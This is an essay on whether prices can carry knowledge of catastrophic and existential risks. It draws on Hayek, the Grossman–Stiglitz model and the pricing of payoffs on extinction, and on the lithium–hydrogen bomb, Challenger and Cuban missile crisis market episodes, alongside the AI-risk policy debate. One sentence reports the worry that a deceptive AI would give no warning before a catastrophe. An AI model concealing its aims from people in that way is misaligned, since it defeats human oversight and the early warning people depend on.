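# Whether markets aggregate knowledge about catastrophic and existential risks

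## Hayek's argument and what a price needs in order to carry knowledge

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was an Austrian-British economist and a lifelong opponent of central planning. His main argument against it was that the facts a planner would need are scattered among millions of people, and no person or office has them all. Economists call this dispersed knowledge. Hayek held that market prices let people act on what others know without anybody having to collect it. Economics courses now teach some version of this argument for ordinary goods.

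Whether Hayek's argument extends to disasters is much less settled. Reactor meltdowns and banking collapses are tail risks, meaning they are very unlikely and very bad, so traders get few chances to learn how to price them. Existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, add another difficulty because there may be nobody left to collect a winning bet. The question has become practical in the dispute over artificial intelligence, where opponents of government limits often cite Hayek and some ask why people who fear the technology are not betting against the stock market.

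### How news of a tin shortage travels

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no one mind has all the facts about resources, techniques and wants. If one did, finding the best use of everything would be a matter of logic, which is the problem economists of the time usually solved. Much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a ship about to sail half empty, an idle machine or surplus stock in a warehouse. Such facts go stale quickly. They are also lost in statistics, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. So the person on the spot should make the decision, but that person knows little about the rest of the economy and needs some way of fitting the decision into it.

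Hayek uses tin to show how this happens. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, the few people who know buy more of it or offer less, and its price rises. A can manufacturer on another continent, who has heard nothing, finds that tin costs more and uses less of it. Some manufacturers switch to a substitute, whose price then rises too, and the effect spreads to substitutes for that substitute. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin "without more than perhaps a handful of people knowing the cause".

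Hayek thought it significant that a can maker need not know why tin has become scarce. This plainly saves the can maker effort, but the benefit of not needing to know the cause is less clear for hazards. If shares in a reactor builder fall, people living near one of its reactors would want to know whether the firm has lost a customer or the containment vessel has a crack.

Hayek also made a concession that people who cite the essay tend to leave out. He granted that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge available, though somebody still has to choose the experts. He thought this was a small part of the whole problem, but it may be a large part for existential risk, since how a pathogen spreads or where an asteroid is heading is scientific knowledge. Other relevant facts are of the kind Hayek emphasized, such as the fact that a particular laboratory skipped a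 particular test last week.

Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), arguing that competition brings out facts that would otherwise stay unknown or at least unused. Nobody would hold a race if they knew the winner in advance. Prices direct people's attention to where searching is worthwhile, and people whose expectations turn out wrong lose money and revise their plans. Hayek compared this to negative feedback in a self-regulating system. This feedback works well when mistakes are frequent and small, but nobody would be left to revise a plan after an extinction.

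The lecture admits that the theory is hard to test, because observers can check whether competition found the facts only if they already know them, and in those cases they hardly needed competition. Historical cases allow a partial test, since some secrets come out later and researchers can then check how the price moved while they were still secret.

Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), discussed people who would replace the market. He argued that in economics, unlike much of physics, outcomes depend on many particular facts that no observer can gather. He compared the economist to a spectator at a ball game, who can work out the rules and the general pattern of play but cannot predict the result without knowing the state of each player's heart, lungs and muscles. Policymakers who claim to know more than this are likely to do harm, he thought, and policymakers should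 instead tend the conditions for growth, as a gardener does. One of his targets was *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that used a computer model to warn of a collapse in population and industry. Hayek complained that newspapers gave it enormous publicity and ignored what he called devastating criticism from competent experts.

### Hayek in the dispute over AI

The best-known recent use of these ideas is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). It claims that "Hayek's Knowledge Problem overwhelms any centralized economic system" because people close to the buyer hold the real information. The manifesto names Hayek as one of its patron saints. It also lists "existential risk" among the names for what it describes as a sixty-year campaign of demoralization, and it calls deaths that AI would have prevented if it had not been delayed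 "a form of murder".

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, took a more careful line in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), published on Marginal Revolution, a blog Cowen co-writes. Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of printing when it began. Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. In Cowen's view, people who argue themselves into alarm think the future is more predictable than it is, and at some point their "inner Hayekian" should pull them back. Cowen still favoured AI safety work, and had funded some, but concluded that society should go ahead with AI.

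The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that ignorance about an outcome is no reason to expect a good one. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile alien starship approaching, we could list dozens of things its crew might want, but the length of the list would not tell us how likely they were to kill us. Alexander put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% and asked Cowen for his own number. Alexander seems to be right on this point, since Hayek's warning about pretended knowledge applies to confident forecasts of safety as much as to confident forecasts of doom. But his reply hardly addresses Cowen's separate argument for going ahead, which is that the stable world of recent decades is ending anyway, so standing still is not an option.

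By 2026, writers were using Hayek's argument against specific legislation. In September 2026, Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, wrote in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values, is not an equation anyone can compute. Thierer used Hayek to argue against proposals for a pause, for licensing modelled on drug approval and for enforcement by international treaty. *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, extends the point to every level of American government, arguing that neither federal nor state regulators know what AI should become.

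An office that had to decide what AI should become would face the problem Hayek described, but one that only had to decide whether a company may release a system that failed a safety test would need far less knowledge, and mostly of the scientific kind, on which Hayek made concessions. Acemoglu (2023), an economist critical of how the technology is developing, noted that Hayek's arguments served for decades as a basis for rejecting all kinds of regulation. The tin example doesn't support so broad a use. None of these writers shows that any existing price contains what people know about the danger. A price must meet several conditions to do so.

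### Five conditions

Hayek did not list them, but they come out of the tin example if one takes its parts away one at a time. A price carries knowledge of a danger when:

1. somebody knows the relevant facts, or can find them out;
2. that person can trade;
3. being right pays;
4. the payment comes in a state of the world where money is useful;
5. the harm falls on the people whose trades set the price.

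If a tin mine's roof is about to fall and nobody has inspected it, the price of tin cannot reflect the danger unless people hold pieces of the evidence. One miner may have heard a crack and another may have seen water, and a market can combine such pieces even if each means little alone. Somebody may also inspect the roof if the reward is large enough, which is Hayek's point about discovery. But if no inspection could yet show whether the roof will fall, traders can only average their guesses.

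Suppose the mine's engineer has seen the crack. That knowledge may still not reach the price, because the engineer may be sworn to secrecy, the law may forbid insiders to trade, or there may be no asset whose value depends on the roof. A price also reflects opinions roughly in proportion to the capital behind them, so a small group with little money can be right for years without moving it.

Traders must also expect to earn more from information than they spend to get it. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that a market in which information is costly cannot settle at a price that reveals all of it. If the price did reveal everything, nobody would pay for information, because they could learn it from the price for free. But if nobody paid for it, the price would contain none, and buying it would become worthwhile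 again.

What it can settle at is a price that reveals part. In the Grossman–Stiglitz model the return on an asset has one component that a trader can discover for a fee, *c*, and another that nobody can discover. The supply of the asset also varies at random, so a person watching the price cannot be sure whether a rise comes from informed buying or from a shortage of sellers. Traders pay the fee until the informed are no better off, after the cost, than those who just watch the price. At that point the share of the discoverable variation that stays hidden from anyone watching the price is

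(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variance of the discoverable component divided by the variance of the undiscoverable one. If *ac* is 0.05 and *n* is 1, about a tenth of what could be known is missing from the price. If *n* is only 0.2, because research can resolve little of the total uncertainty, more than half is missing. Once *n* falls below about 0.105, nobody pays the fee and the price contains none of it. These figures are only an illustration, because the model assumes bell-shaped returns, which fit rare disasters badly. The more important result is that prices contain less of what could be known when research is expensive and leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved, both of which are usually true of research on unprecedented catastrophes.

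Rarity also weakens the reward for being right. Suppose a trader correctly believes that a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, while everyone else believes the chance is one in ten thousand. Protection at the market's price is an excellent deal. Yet there is about a 97% chance that the disaster never happens during a thirty-year career, in which case the trader pays premiums every year and receives nothing. Clients would find it hard to tell this trader from one whose beliefs were wrong.

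The condition about who bears the harm is different because it can fail even when every trader is perfectly informed. In Hayek's example, the users of tin suffer from the shortage themselves, which is why a higher price makes them economise. Suppose instead that smelting tin poisons a river, and neither the smelter nor the can maker drinks from it. The poisoning is an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Even if everyone in the trade knows about the poison, tin will cost the same as before. The smelter's shares may also be priced correctly, since their price reflects what the owners will receive and the owners do not pay for the damage to the river. Courts can shift part of the cost to the owners by awarding damages, but only up to what the firm can pay.

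A separate contract that paid out if the river became poisonous could reveal the probability of that happening even though the victims are outsiders, but it would not make the smelter stop. Hayek's tin price both informs people and gives them a reason to act, whereas the price of a contract on an externality can inform people without giving the company responsible a reason to prevent the harm. Extinction is an unusual case because the company's owners would die with everyone else, which gives them some reason to be careful. However, they weigh their own lives against their own expected gains, and the company's share price does not reflect the lives of some eight billion other people.

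### Pricing a payment on extinction

The condition that money must be useful when it arrives has an exact form. Finance theory gives the value of any asset as

V = E[M × Y]

where V is the price today and Y is what the asset pays in a given future state of the world. M is the discount factor, what one unit of money in that state is worth to investors today. E stands for the average over all possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In words: for each state, multiply the payment by the worth of money there and by the chance of the state, then add up the results.

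M varies with the outcome. Suppose a city has a 1% chance of flooding and a contract pays $100 if it does. If investors value a dollar after the flood as much as a dollar today, the contract is worth $1. But people value money more when they have just lost their houses, and if M is 1.5 after the flood, the contract is worth $1.50. This is why cover against large disasters tends to cost more than its average payout. In a survivable catastrophe, one after which courts, markets and people to be paid still exist, M can keep rising as the damage gets worse, but at extinction it drops to zero because nobody is left to spend anything.

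Now take a contract that pays $100 if humanity goes extinct within a year. With a 1% chance of extinction its value is

0.01 × 0 × $100 + 0.99 × M × $0 = $0

and with a 50% chance it is

0.50 × 0 × $100 + 0.50 × M × $0 = $0

The first term of each sum is zero because money is worthless when the contract pays, and the second is zero because the contract does not pay. Even a trader who was certain of doom would offer nothing for the contract. A seller would sell any number of them at any price above zero, since no buyer will ever collect, so the price is zero whatever traders know.

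The reverse contract, which pays $100 if humanity survives, fails too, because an ordinary bond is also worth something only if people are around to be paid. The figures below use an assumed M of 0.96 in every state with survivors.

| Chance of extinction within a year | $100 if extinct | $100 if humanity survives | Ordinary $100 bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0 | $95.04 | $95.04 |
| 50% | $0 | $48.00 | $48.00 |

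The survival contract always costs the same as the bond, so comparing their prices reveals nothing. But the two prices do change together, and a cheaper bond means a higher interest rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who applied this reasoning to AI, argue that either a genuine danger of extinction or explosive economic growth from a well-behaved AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting expected inflation. A high real rate could therefore show that traders expected one of these outcomes, but not which one.

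In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), Cowen replies that a person can be paid during the deterioration before the end of the world. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) advises spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options far out of the money. A put is a right to sell at a fixed price, and a far out-of-the-money put pays only if the market falls a long way. Cowen holds that most bad scenarios pass through stages of visible catastrophe at which the owner could cash in. Some people worried about AI reply that a deceptive AI would give no warning. In Cowen's view, they are then predicting that no evidence in the coming years will persuade even one more investor, which is a strange thing to believe about one's own argument.

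The formula partly supports Cowen. In a crash with survivors, the put pays and money is very valuable, so anyone who expects a frightening period before a catastrophe has a reason to buy the put. But its price then depends on the chance of a catastrophe that investors see coming and that sends shares down while they can still sell. The chance of a sudden extinction, or of one that arrives during a boom, adds nothing to the price.

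A boom is what many of the worried expect. The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen was answering, thought it most likely that AI would lift the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it would kill everyone, and concluded that betting against shares would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish: buy Nvidia, or buy call options, which pay if the market rises sharply. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% and someone who puts it at zero may thus hold the same portfolio, and no one could recover the difference between them from prices. Cowen suspects that people who do not buy the puts do not, deep down, believe in the danger. That may be true of some of them, but their portfolios are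 poor evidence either way. (Taking the money in advance and repaying it if the world survives is another way round the problem, with difficulties of its own.)

### Compared with what

Even if a danger fails all five conditions, a government office would not necessarily do better. Hayek insisted in the 1968 lecture that it is unfair to judge the market "from the top down", against an ideal that nobody knows how to reach, and that we should compare it only with what some other available method would achieve. This rule applies to the market's critics and also to enthusiasts who compare real markets with the worst planner imaginable.

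Whether an agency would do better than a market depends largely on which condition has failed. If nobody has the knowledge, an agency cannot collect it either and can at most pay for research. If somebody has it but cannot trade on it, or would be paid too late to enjoy the money, an official with the power to ask questions might obtain it. Hayek objected that a central office would have to gather fragments of knowledge from a whole society. But the people who know most about the behaviour of an unreleased AI system may number a few hundred, at a handful of companies, and interviewing them is at least possible. If the problem is an externality, an agency may know less than the company and still be useful, because it can make the company's owners bear a cost that would otherwise fall on strangers. It may also abuse that power. The International Center for Law & Economics predicts that politics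 would steadily turn limited oversight of AI into expansive control.

Somebody still has to choose the experts, a difficulty Hayek noted when he made his concession about them in 1945. A market chooses them crudely but without a committee, by taking money from traders who are wrong and giving it to those who are right. A government has to pick its experts in advance, and for an event that has never happened, it has no record of past successes to pick them by.

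## Share prices that revealed hidden facts: the hydrogen bomb and the Challenger disaster

Two episodes from the American stock market are often cited as examples of prices revealing what officials had kept secret or did not yet know. In the first, an economist used share prices to work out what fuel the hydrogen bomb used. In the second, traders seem to have identified the company responsible for the Challenger disaster within an hour of the accident, while a presidential commission took more than four months.

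### How Alchian identified the bomb's fuel

Armen Alchian was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. The economists there knew that the government was developing a hydrogen bomb and wanted to know which metal it depended on. Alchian asked a colleague, Herman Kahn, who refused to tell him. So Alchian used a government yearbook to find out which companies produced the candidates (thorium, thallium, beryllium and lithium) and called a stockbroker for their share prices. If the bomb worked, the military would need a lot of the metal, so anybody who knew or suspected which metal it was had a reason to buy shares in its producer. Shares in one company, the Lithium Corporation of America, had risen far more than the rest. Alchian circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", which the head of RAND promptly suppressed.

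Share prices had correctly pointed to lithium. The first American hydrogen bomb, tested in November 1952, burned liquid deuterium, which must be kept extremely cold. Lithium deuteride is solid at room temperature, so a bomb that used it could be light enough for an aircraft to carry. The United States first tested such a device in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954.

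RAND destroyed the memo, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the exercise from prices printed in the Wall Street Journal. These are the changes before and after the test:

| Share or index | 31 December 1953 to 26 February 1954 | 26 February to 30 December 1954 | Whole of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation of America | +73% | +224% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corporation | +10% | +49% | +64% |
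| American Smelting and Refining (thallium) | +2% | +57% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides (thorium) | −12% | +84% | +62% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +5% | +36% | +43% |

The lithium share rose from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 on the last trading day before the test. It hardly moved in the first days afterwards, when journalists still thought the device had been an ordinary atomic bomb, and then climbed to $13.125 by 23 March. Ethan Struby, an economist who turned the episode into a classroom exercise, used stricter statistical tests to check whether the rise was larger than the share's normal movements would explain. His results, in *Explosive returns* (2024), support Alchian's inference, though they depend somewhat on which months count as normal.

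The records do not quite match Alchian's account. He remembered the share rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and writing the memo in January, before the test. The share was actually at $3.50 in mid-September and $5.125 at the end of December, and it did not pass $13 until three weeks after the test. Either Alchian wrote the memo later than he remembered or the rise he saw was much smaller, and nobody can now check which.

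It is also unclear how secret lithium's role was. *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs. On 28 January 1954, a month before the test, the Wall Street Journal reported that lithium was the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb that was simpler, cheaper and easier to transport, and it named the Lithium Corporation as one of three producers. The company was also doing well in its ordinary business of supplying makers of grease and ceramics. It earned $113,071 in the first nine months of 1953, up from $16,446 in the same period of 1952. Newhard argues that no single news story from those months explains such a large rise in the share price, and suspects that people with inside knowledge were buying, which the courts did not yet forbid.

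That may be right, but the price could have reached the same level without a leak if enough investors connected the newspaper reports with the company's accounts. In that case, Alchian's inference would still show that prices combined scattered public clues into one figure that an outsider could find with a yearbook and a telephone, which is close to what Hayek claimed about the price of tin. But it would be much weaker evidence that prices can reveal a well-kept secret.

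### Four contractors on the morning of 28 January 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart at 11:39 a.m., shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The news reached the Dow Jones wire at 11:47. Four large publicly traded companies had built or serviced the shuttle, and nobody had yet announced which of them, if any, was to blame. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) traces the minute-by-minute trading in all four stocks.

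All four stocks fell at first. Rockwell lost as much as 6%, Lockheed 5% and Martin Marietta more than 8%, but buyers kept coming forward and all three soon recovered much of the loss. Morton Thiokol had so many sellers and so few buyers that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in its stock at 11:52. The first trade after the halt, on Nasdaq at 12:36, was 6% below the price before the explosion, and the price kept falling all afternoon.

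| Company | Part in the shuttle programme | Share of sales from NASA | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Solid-fuel booster rockets | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| Rockwell International | Orbiter and main engines | 11.9% | 2.5% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.5% | 2.1% |

Thiokol's fall was more than six times the standard deviation of its daily returns, while none of the other falls reached two standard deviations. The next morning's New York Times reported that there were no ideas yet about the cause, and mentioned fears of a leak in the fuel tank, which Martin Marietta made. In June the presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's boosters were at fault. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between booster segments had lost their springiness in the cold and let hot gas escape.

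Thiokol's greater dependence on the shuttle probably explains only part of why its shares fell further than the other contractors'. The economist John Quiggin raised this dependence as an objection in Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005). James Surowiecki, whose book *The Wisdom of Crowds* had made the case famous, conceded that it might explain part of the gap, but added that Thiokol also made airbags, salt and chemicals. Maloney and Mulherin had estimated the effect. The proportion of Thiokol's sales that came from NASA was a little under twice the average for the other three contractors, whose shares fell by about 2.6% on average. So if investors feared only a delay to the shuttle programme, Thiokol's shares should have fallen by about 4.5%. This assumes that a dollar of NASA business was equally profitable for every contractor. That assumption may be wrong, but it would have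 to be badly wrong to account for the remaining 7 percentage points of Thiokol's fall.

The roughly $200 million that Thiokol's shareholders lost that day also looks reasonable in hindsight. The company later paid $7 million towards settlements with the astronauts' families, forfeited $10 million to NASA, did $409 million of repair work at no profit and withdrew from the bidding for a $1.5 billion contract. Assuming a 10% profit margin on the repair work and the contract, these costs come to roughly $207 million. The match is partly luck, since the total depends on the assumed margin and is not adjusted for the years that passed before the losses came.

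One correct pick from four companies is a small sample, and a random pick would have been right a quarter of the time. If the fuel tank had been at fault, the market's pick would have been wrong and few people would now remember the case. But Maloney and Mulherin point to earlier research on airline crashes in which share prices also indicated the party at fault. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (Blose, Bornkamp, Brier and colleagues, 1996), a separate study of the explosion, found that investors had identified Thiokol as the firm most likely to suffer, though it put this at "within days" of the explosion.

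### Who was selling?

People at Thiokol who knew about the seals are the most obvious candidates for having traded on inside knowledge. Maloney and Mulherin searched the official record of trades by company insiders and found none on the day of the explosion. The closest in time was a divisional officer's sale of 5,000 shares almost four weeks later. Informed trades could still be missing from that record, because the people who knew most were engineers and junior managers, whom the law did not require to report their trades.

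Maloney and Mulherin looked for profits from trading on knowledge of the explosion's cause. Between the explosion and the halt in trading, investors traded 52,500 Thiokol shares. Even if every seller had known the cause, together they avoided losses of only about $114,000. Someone who knew that the other three companies were blameless could have bought all of their shares that changed hands during the decline and sold them at the close, but would have earned only 0.5% on a day when the Dow rose 1.1%. Maloney and Mulherin could not determine who brought the information to the market, or how, but they suggest that floor traders may have inferred the answer from early sell orders or telephoned rocket scientists. The halt was also a clue, since everyone could see which of the four stocks had run out of buyers.

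How reliable the method is depends on who was selling. If engineers were, the price reflected real knowledge of the seals. But if traders only made a good guess that a booster full of burning fuel was the part most likely to fail, the same reasoning might go wrong next time.

### The warning of the night before

Some people had known about the danger well before the launch. Since 1982, NASA had classed the O-rings as a part that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. A NASA analyst wrote a memo about them in July 1985, and that October Thiokol asked for help with the problem at a meeting of automotive engineers. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony about the events of 27 January, when the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

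Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon in Utah and argued for a delay. On a call with NASA that began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, they recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, in January 1985, soot had blown past the first O-ring and blackened the grease behind it. Somebody on the call objected that a launch at 75°F had also left soot. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, replied that the colder flight had left much more, but when NASA asked him to quantify the concern, he didn't have the data to do so. A NASA official called the recommendation appalling. Thiokol's managers then left the call for half an hour, and one of them asked the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. they came back and recommended the launch.

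Thiokol's share price reflected none of this. Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual trading or short selling (selling borrowed shares to profit if the price falls) around earlier launches. Thiokol's shares were slightly up on the morning of the disaster.

Of the five conditions for a price to carry knowledge, the one that most clearly failed was that informed people must be able to trade. The engineers finished arguing hours after the exchange had closed, and Challenger launched about two hours after it reopened. By 1986 the law also forbade employees to trade on what they had learned at work. Engineers who cared about the astronauts would probably not have responded to losing the argument by trading anyway.

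Even if they had been free to trade and everyone had believed them, they would have made very little money by being right. Thiokol's shares cost about $37 and lost 12%, or roughly $4.40, when the disaster happened. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing the shuttle should therefore have lowered the price by about four cents, at a time when shares moved in steps of 12.5 cents. Even if the cold had raised the chance to one in ten, the price should have fallen by only 44 cents, or 1.2%, which is less than the standard deviation of its daily movements. Nobody at NASA could have recognized such a small drop as a warning. The share price became informative only after the explosion, when investors were judging who would pay for the disaster.

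The share price also reflected little of the value of the astronauts' lives. Settlements with their families were less than 4% of the costs that Maloney and Mulherin add up, and most of the rest was lost business with NASA.

### What NASA's managers believed

NASA's managers did no better with the same knowledge, although they could have had it for free. The four officials in charge of the shuttle programme, the space centre and the launch told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Managers lower down had not passed them on because they treated the matter as settled. The people who certified the flight had also not told the four officials that one of those lower managers had waived a formal launch restriction, imposed because of the seals, six times in a row. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known this. The knowledge was dispersed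 among only a few dozen people, many of them on the same telephone call, yet it did not reach the person who needed it.

The pressure of the meeting had also reversed the burden of proof. Thiokol's vice president for engineering said that the company was used to showing NASA that a rocket was ready, but that evening it was trying to prove that the rocket would fail, and could not. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation "in order to accommodate a major customer". Commercial incentives inside the company therefore worked against safety while its shareholders had $200 million at risk.

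Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked how likely people at NASA had thought it was that a shuttle would be lost. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA officials argued that a vehicle carrying people must have a probability of success "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to one or that it ought to be. They also treated the seals' past survival as evidence of safety. In one case hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three, though the rings were not designed to erode at all.

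The engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, and NASA's own engineers estimated 1 in 300. The most useful figure came from a range safety officer who had counted past failures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that great care might bring this below 1 in 100. The shuttle programme eventually lost two vehicles in 135 flights. Anyone willing to use the officer's count could have done so without a market or inside knowledge, but the count was possible because rockets had failed often before.

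### What the designers of Castle Bravo missed

The designers of the lithium bomb had no such record to count. They expected Castle Bravo to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT, but it released that of fifteen million. They were relying on the lithium-6 that made up about 40% of the device's lithium, and expected the other 60%, lithium-7, to contribute little. Harold Agnew, a physicist who worked on the test, later explained that the group measuring lithium's reactions had used a technique that missed an important one, in which a neutron striking lithium-7 knocks out two neutrons and leaves lithium-6, which then burned like the rest.

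These were the kind of experts Hayek had made his concession about, and they were wrong by a factor of two and a half. They needed a better measurement. No market could have corrected them, because no trader knew the missing fact.

Brookings' *Castle Bravo* blames the miscalculation for the radioactive contamination that followed, which overexposed about 665 islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, disagree, pointing out that a later seven-megaton test produced a cloud nearly as large, so fallout would have reached inhabited atolls even if Bravo had performed as planned. The location also mattered. The scientists set Bravo off over a coral reef because they wanted measurements that were hard to make from a barge or an aircraft, and the reef filled the cloud with heavy particles that fell quickly. If Kunkle and Ristvet are right, a correct forecast of the yield would not have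 spared the islanders. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the device, and Ristvet at a defence agency, so neither is disinterested, but their comparison of the two clouds rests on measurements.

The price of lithium shares would not have helped them either. On 12 March 1954 the Wall Street Journal reported that the tests had exposed 28 Americans and 236 islanders to radiation. According to Newhard, the Lithium Corporation's shares fell 25 cents but reached a new high within two weeks.

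## Share prices and household saving under the threat of nuclear war

Eight years after Castle Bravo, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to using hydrogen bombs on each other. On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy's advisers showed him spy-plane photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret until the evening of Monday 22 October, when he announced on television that the navy would stop further weapons from reaching the island. On Sunday 28 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The New York Stock Exchange traded throughout that week, so its records show what investors did when they might have had only days to live.

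### The American market in October 1962

Share prices fell the day after Kennedy's speech, but they had already fallen further on two other days that year. The figures below come from *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) and *What Moves Stock Prices?* (Cutler, Poterba and Summers, 1988). Cutler, Poterba and Summers looked up how the New York Times had explained the market's largest daily movements.

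| Date | Change in the S&P 500 index | News |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 1962 | −6.68% | Kennedy's dispute with the steel industry |
| 4 June 1962 | −3.55% | Profit-taking |
| 23 October 1962 | −2.67% | Kennedy's speech the evening before |
| 24 October 1962 | +3.22% | Khrushchev promises no rash decisions |
| 22 November 1963 | −2.81% | Assassination of Kennedy |

Canadian shares lost 1.8% on 23 October, while Mexican shares rose. Time magazine reported that gold in London reached its highest price of the year, and that speculators bid up sugar, grain and copper. InvestorPlace's *What Happens to Stocks When Disaster Strikes?* reports that the American market lost less than 1% over the week and gained 3.5% in the two days after the threat faded.

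People close to the Cuban missile crisis later described it in much more alarming terms. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, said Kennedy thought the chance of war had been between one in three and even. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that only luck had prevented a nuclear war, and the historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked for Kennedy, called the crisis "the most dangerous event in human history". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was calmer and thought the risk of nuclear use might have been as large as 1 in 100.

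If a nuclear war would have destroyed 80% of the value of American shares, a one-in-three chance of war should have lowered prices by about 27%, ten times the actual fall. Bundy's estimate of 1% would have justified a fall of only 0.8%, so by that standard investors overreacted.

### Art Cashin's trade

Art Cashin, who later ran floor operations at the exchange for the bank UBS, was a young trader at the time. Benzinga carries a story that he told the investor Barry Ritholtz over dinner. During the crisis, word spread on the floor that Soviet missiles were in the air and would land in 11 minutes. Cashin rushed to sell short but failed. When the missiles did not arrive, he told his boss, who explained that the right trade at the end of the world is to buy, because the world never does end. In another version of the story, the boss reasoned that trades would never settle if a nuclear war killed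 everyone, and that prices would rise if the crisis ended peacefully.

"It never does" is a forecast that could be wrong, but the argument about settlement holds at any odds, for the same reason that a contract paying out on extinction is always worthless. Suppose a share costs $100 and will rise to $105 if the crisis passes, so that a buyer gains $5 and a short seller loses $5. If the missiles land, nobody pays or collects anything. The buyer's expected gain is $4.95 with a 1% chance of annihilation, and still 50 cents with a 90% chance. Traders who reason this way will keep buying until the price is close to $105, whatever they believe about the missiles.

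Some kind of market might have survived a nuclear war, and many Americans expected one to. *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?* (Finer 2021), a doctoral thesis on the crisis, cites a 1963 survey in which most respondents thought the country could recover from a nuclear war, although another poll found that most people put their own chance of survival at no better than even. So suppose instead that a share will be worth $100 after a peaceful settlement, $20 after a war that markets survive, and nothing after annihilation. Cash would also be worthless after annihilation, so that possibility doesn't affect the cash price of a share. The price is therefore the average of $100 and $20, weighted by how likely each outcome is if markets survive.

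| Peace | War that markets survive | Annihilation | Share price in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3% | 0% | $97.60 |
| 48.5% | 1.5% | 50% | $97.60 |
| 9.7% | 0.3% | 90% | $97.60 |

All three rows give a fall of 2.4%, close to the actual fall on 23 October. The price depends only on the odds of a survivable war against peace, which are 3 to 97 in every row. If investors value money more after a war, as they probably do, an even smaller chance of one would produce the same fall. The calm of 1962 is therefore some evidence that investors thought a war with survivors much less likely than peace, but it is not evidence of how likely they thought annihilation was.

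### Spending instead of saving

The table assumes that people keep their wealth in shares or cash. Somebody who expects the world to end can do better by spending the money first, and this needs no contract and nobody on the other side to pay up. Consider a couple saving for a retirement twenty years away. If they think there is a 2% chance of annihilation every year, their chance of reaching that retirement is 0.98 multiplied by itself twenty times, or 67%. For them this is much like earning two percentage points less interest on their savings, so they have a reason to save less. (This is why Chow, Halperin and Mazlish expect a danger of extinction to raise interest rates.)

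The economist Joel Slemrod looked for this effect in American data. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), published in revised form as *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), Slemrod took a standard equation for predicting the saving rate and added a measure of how threatened people felt. One such measure was the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets closer to midnight when it judges the danger greater. The effect on private saving was large and statistically significant, but Slemrod did not regard the tests as conclusive.

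Caution about this evidence is justified because the Doomsday Clock is a poor measure of how much people fear nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved it only ten times between 1947 and 1981, and a series with so few changes can correlate with a slow drift in saving by chance. The clock also stayed at seven minutes to midnight from 1960 until 1963, so it did not reflect the Cuban missile crisis.

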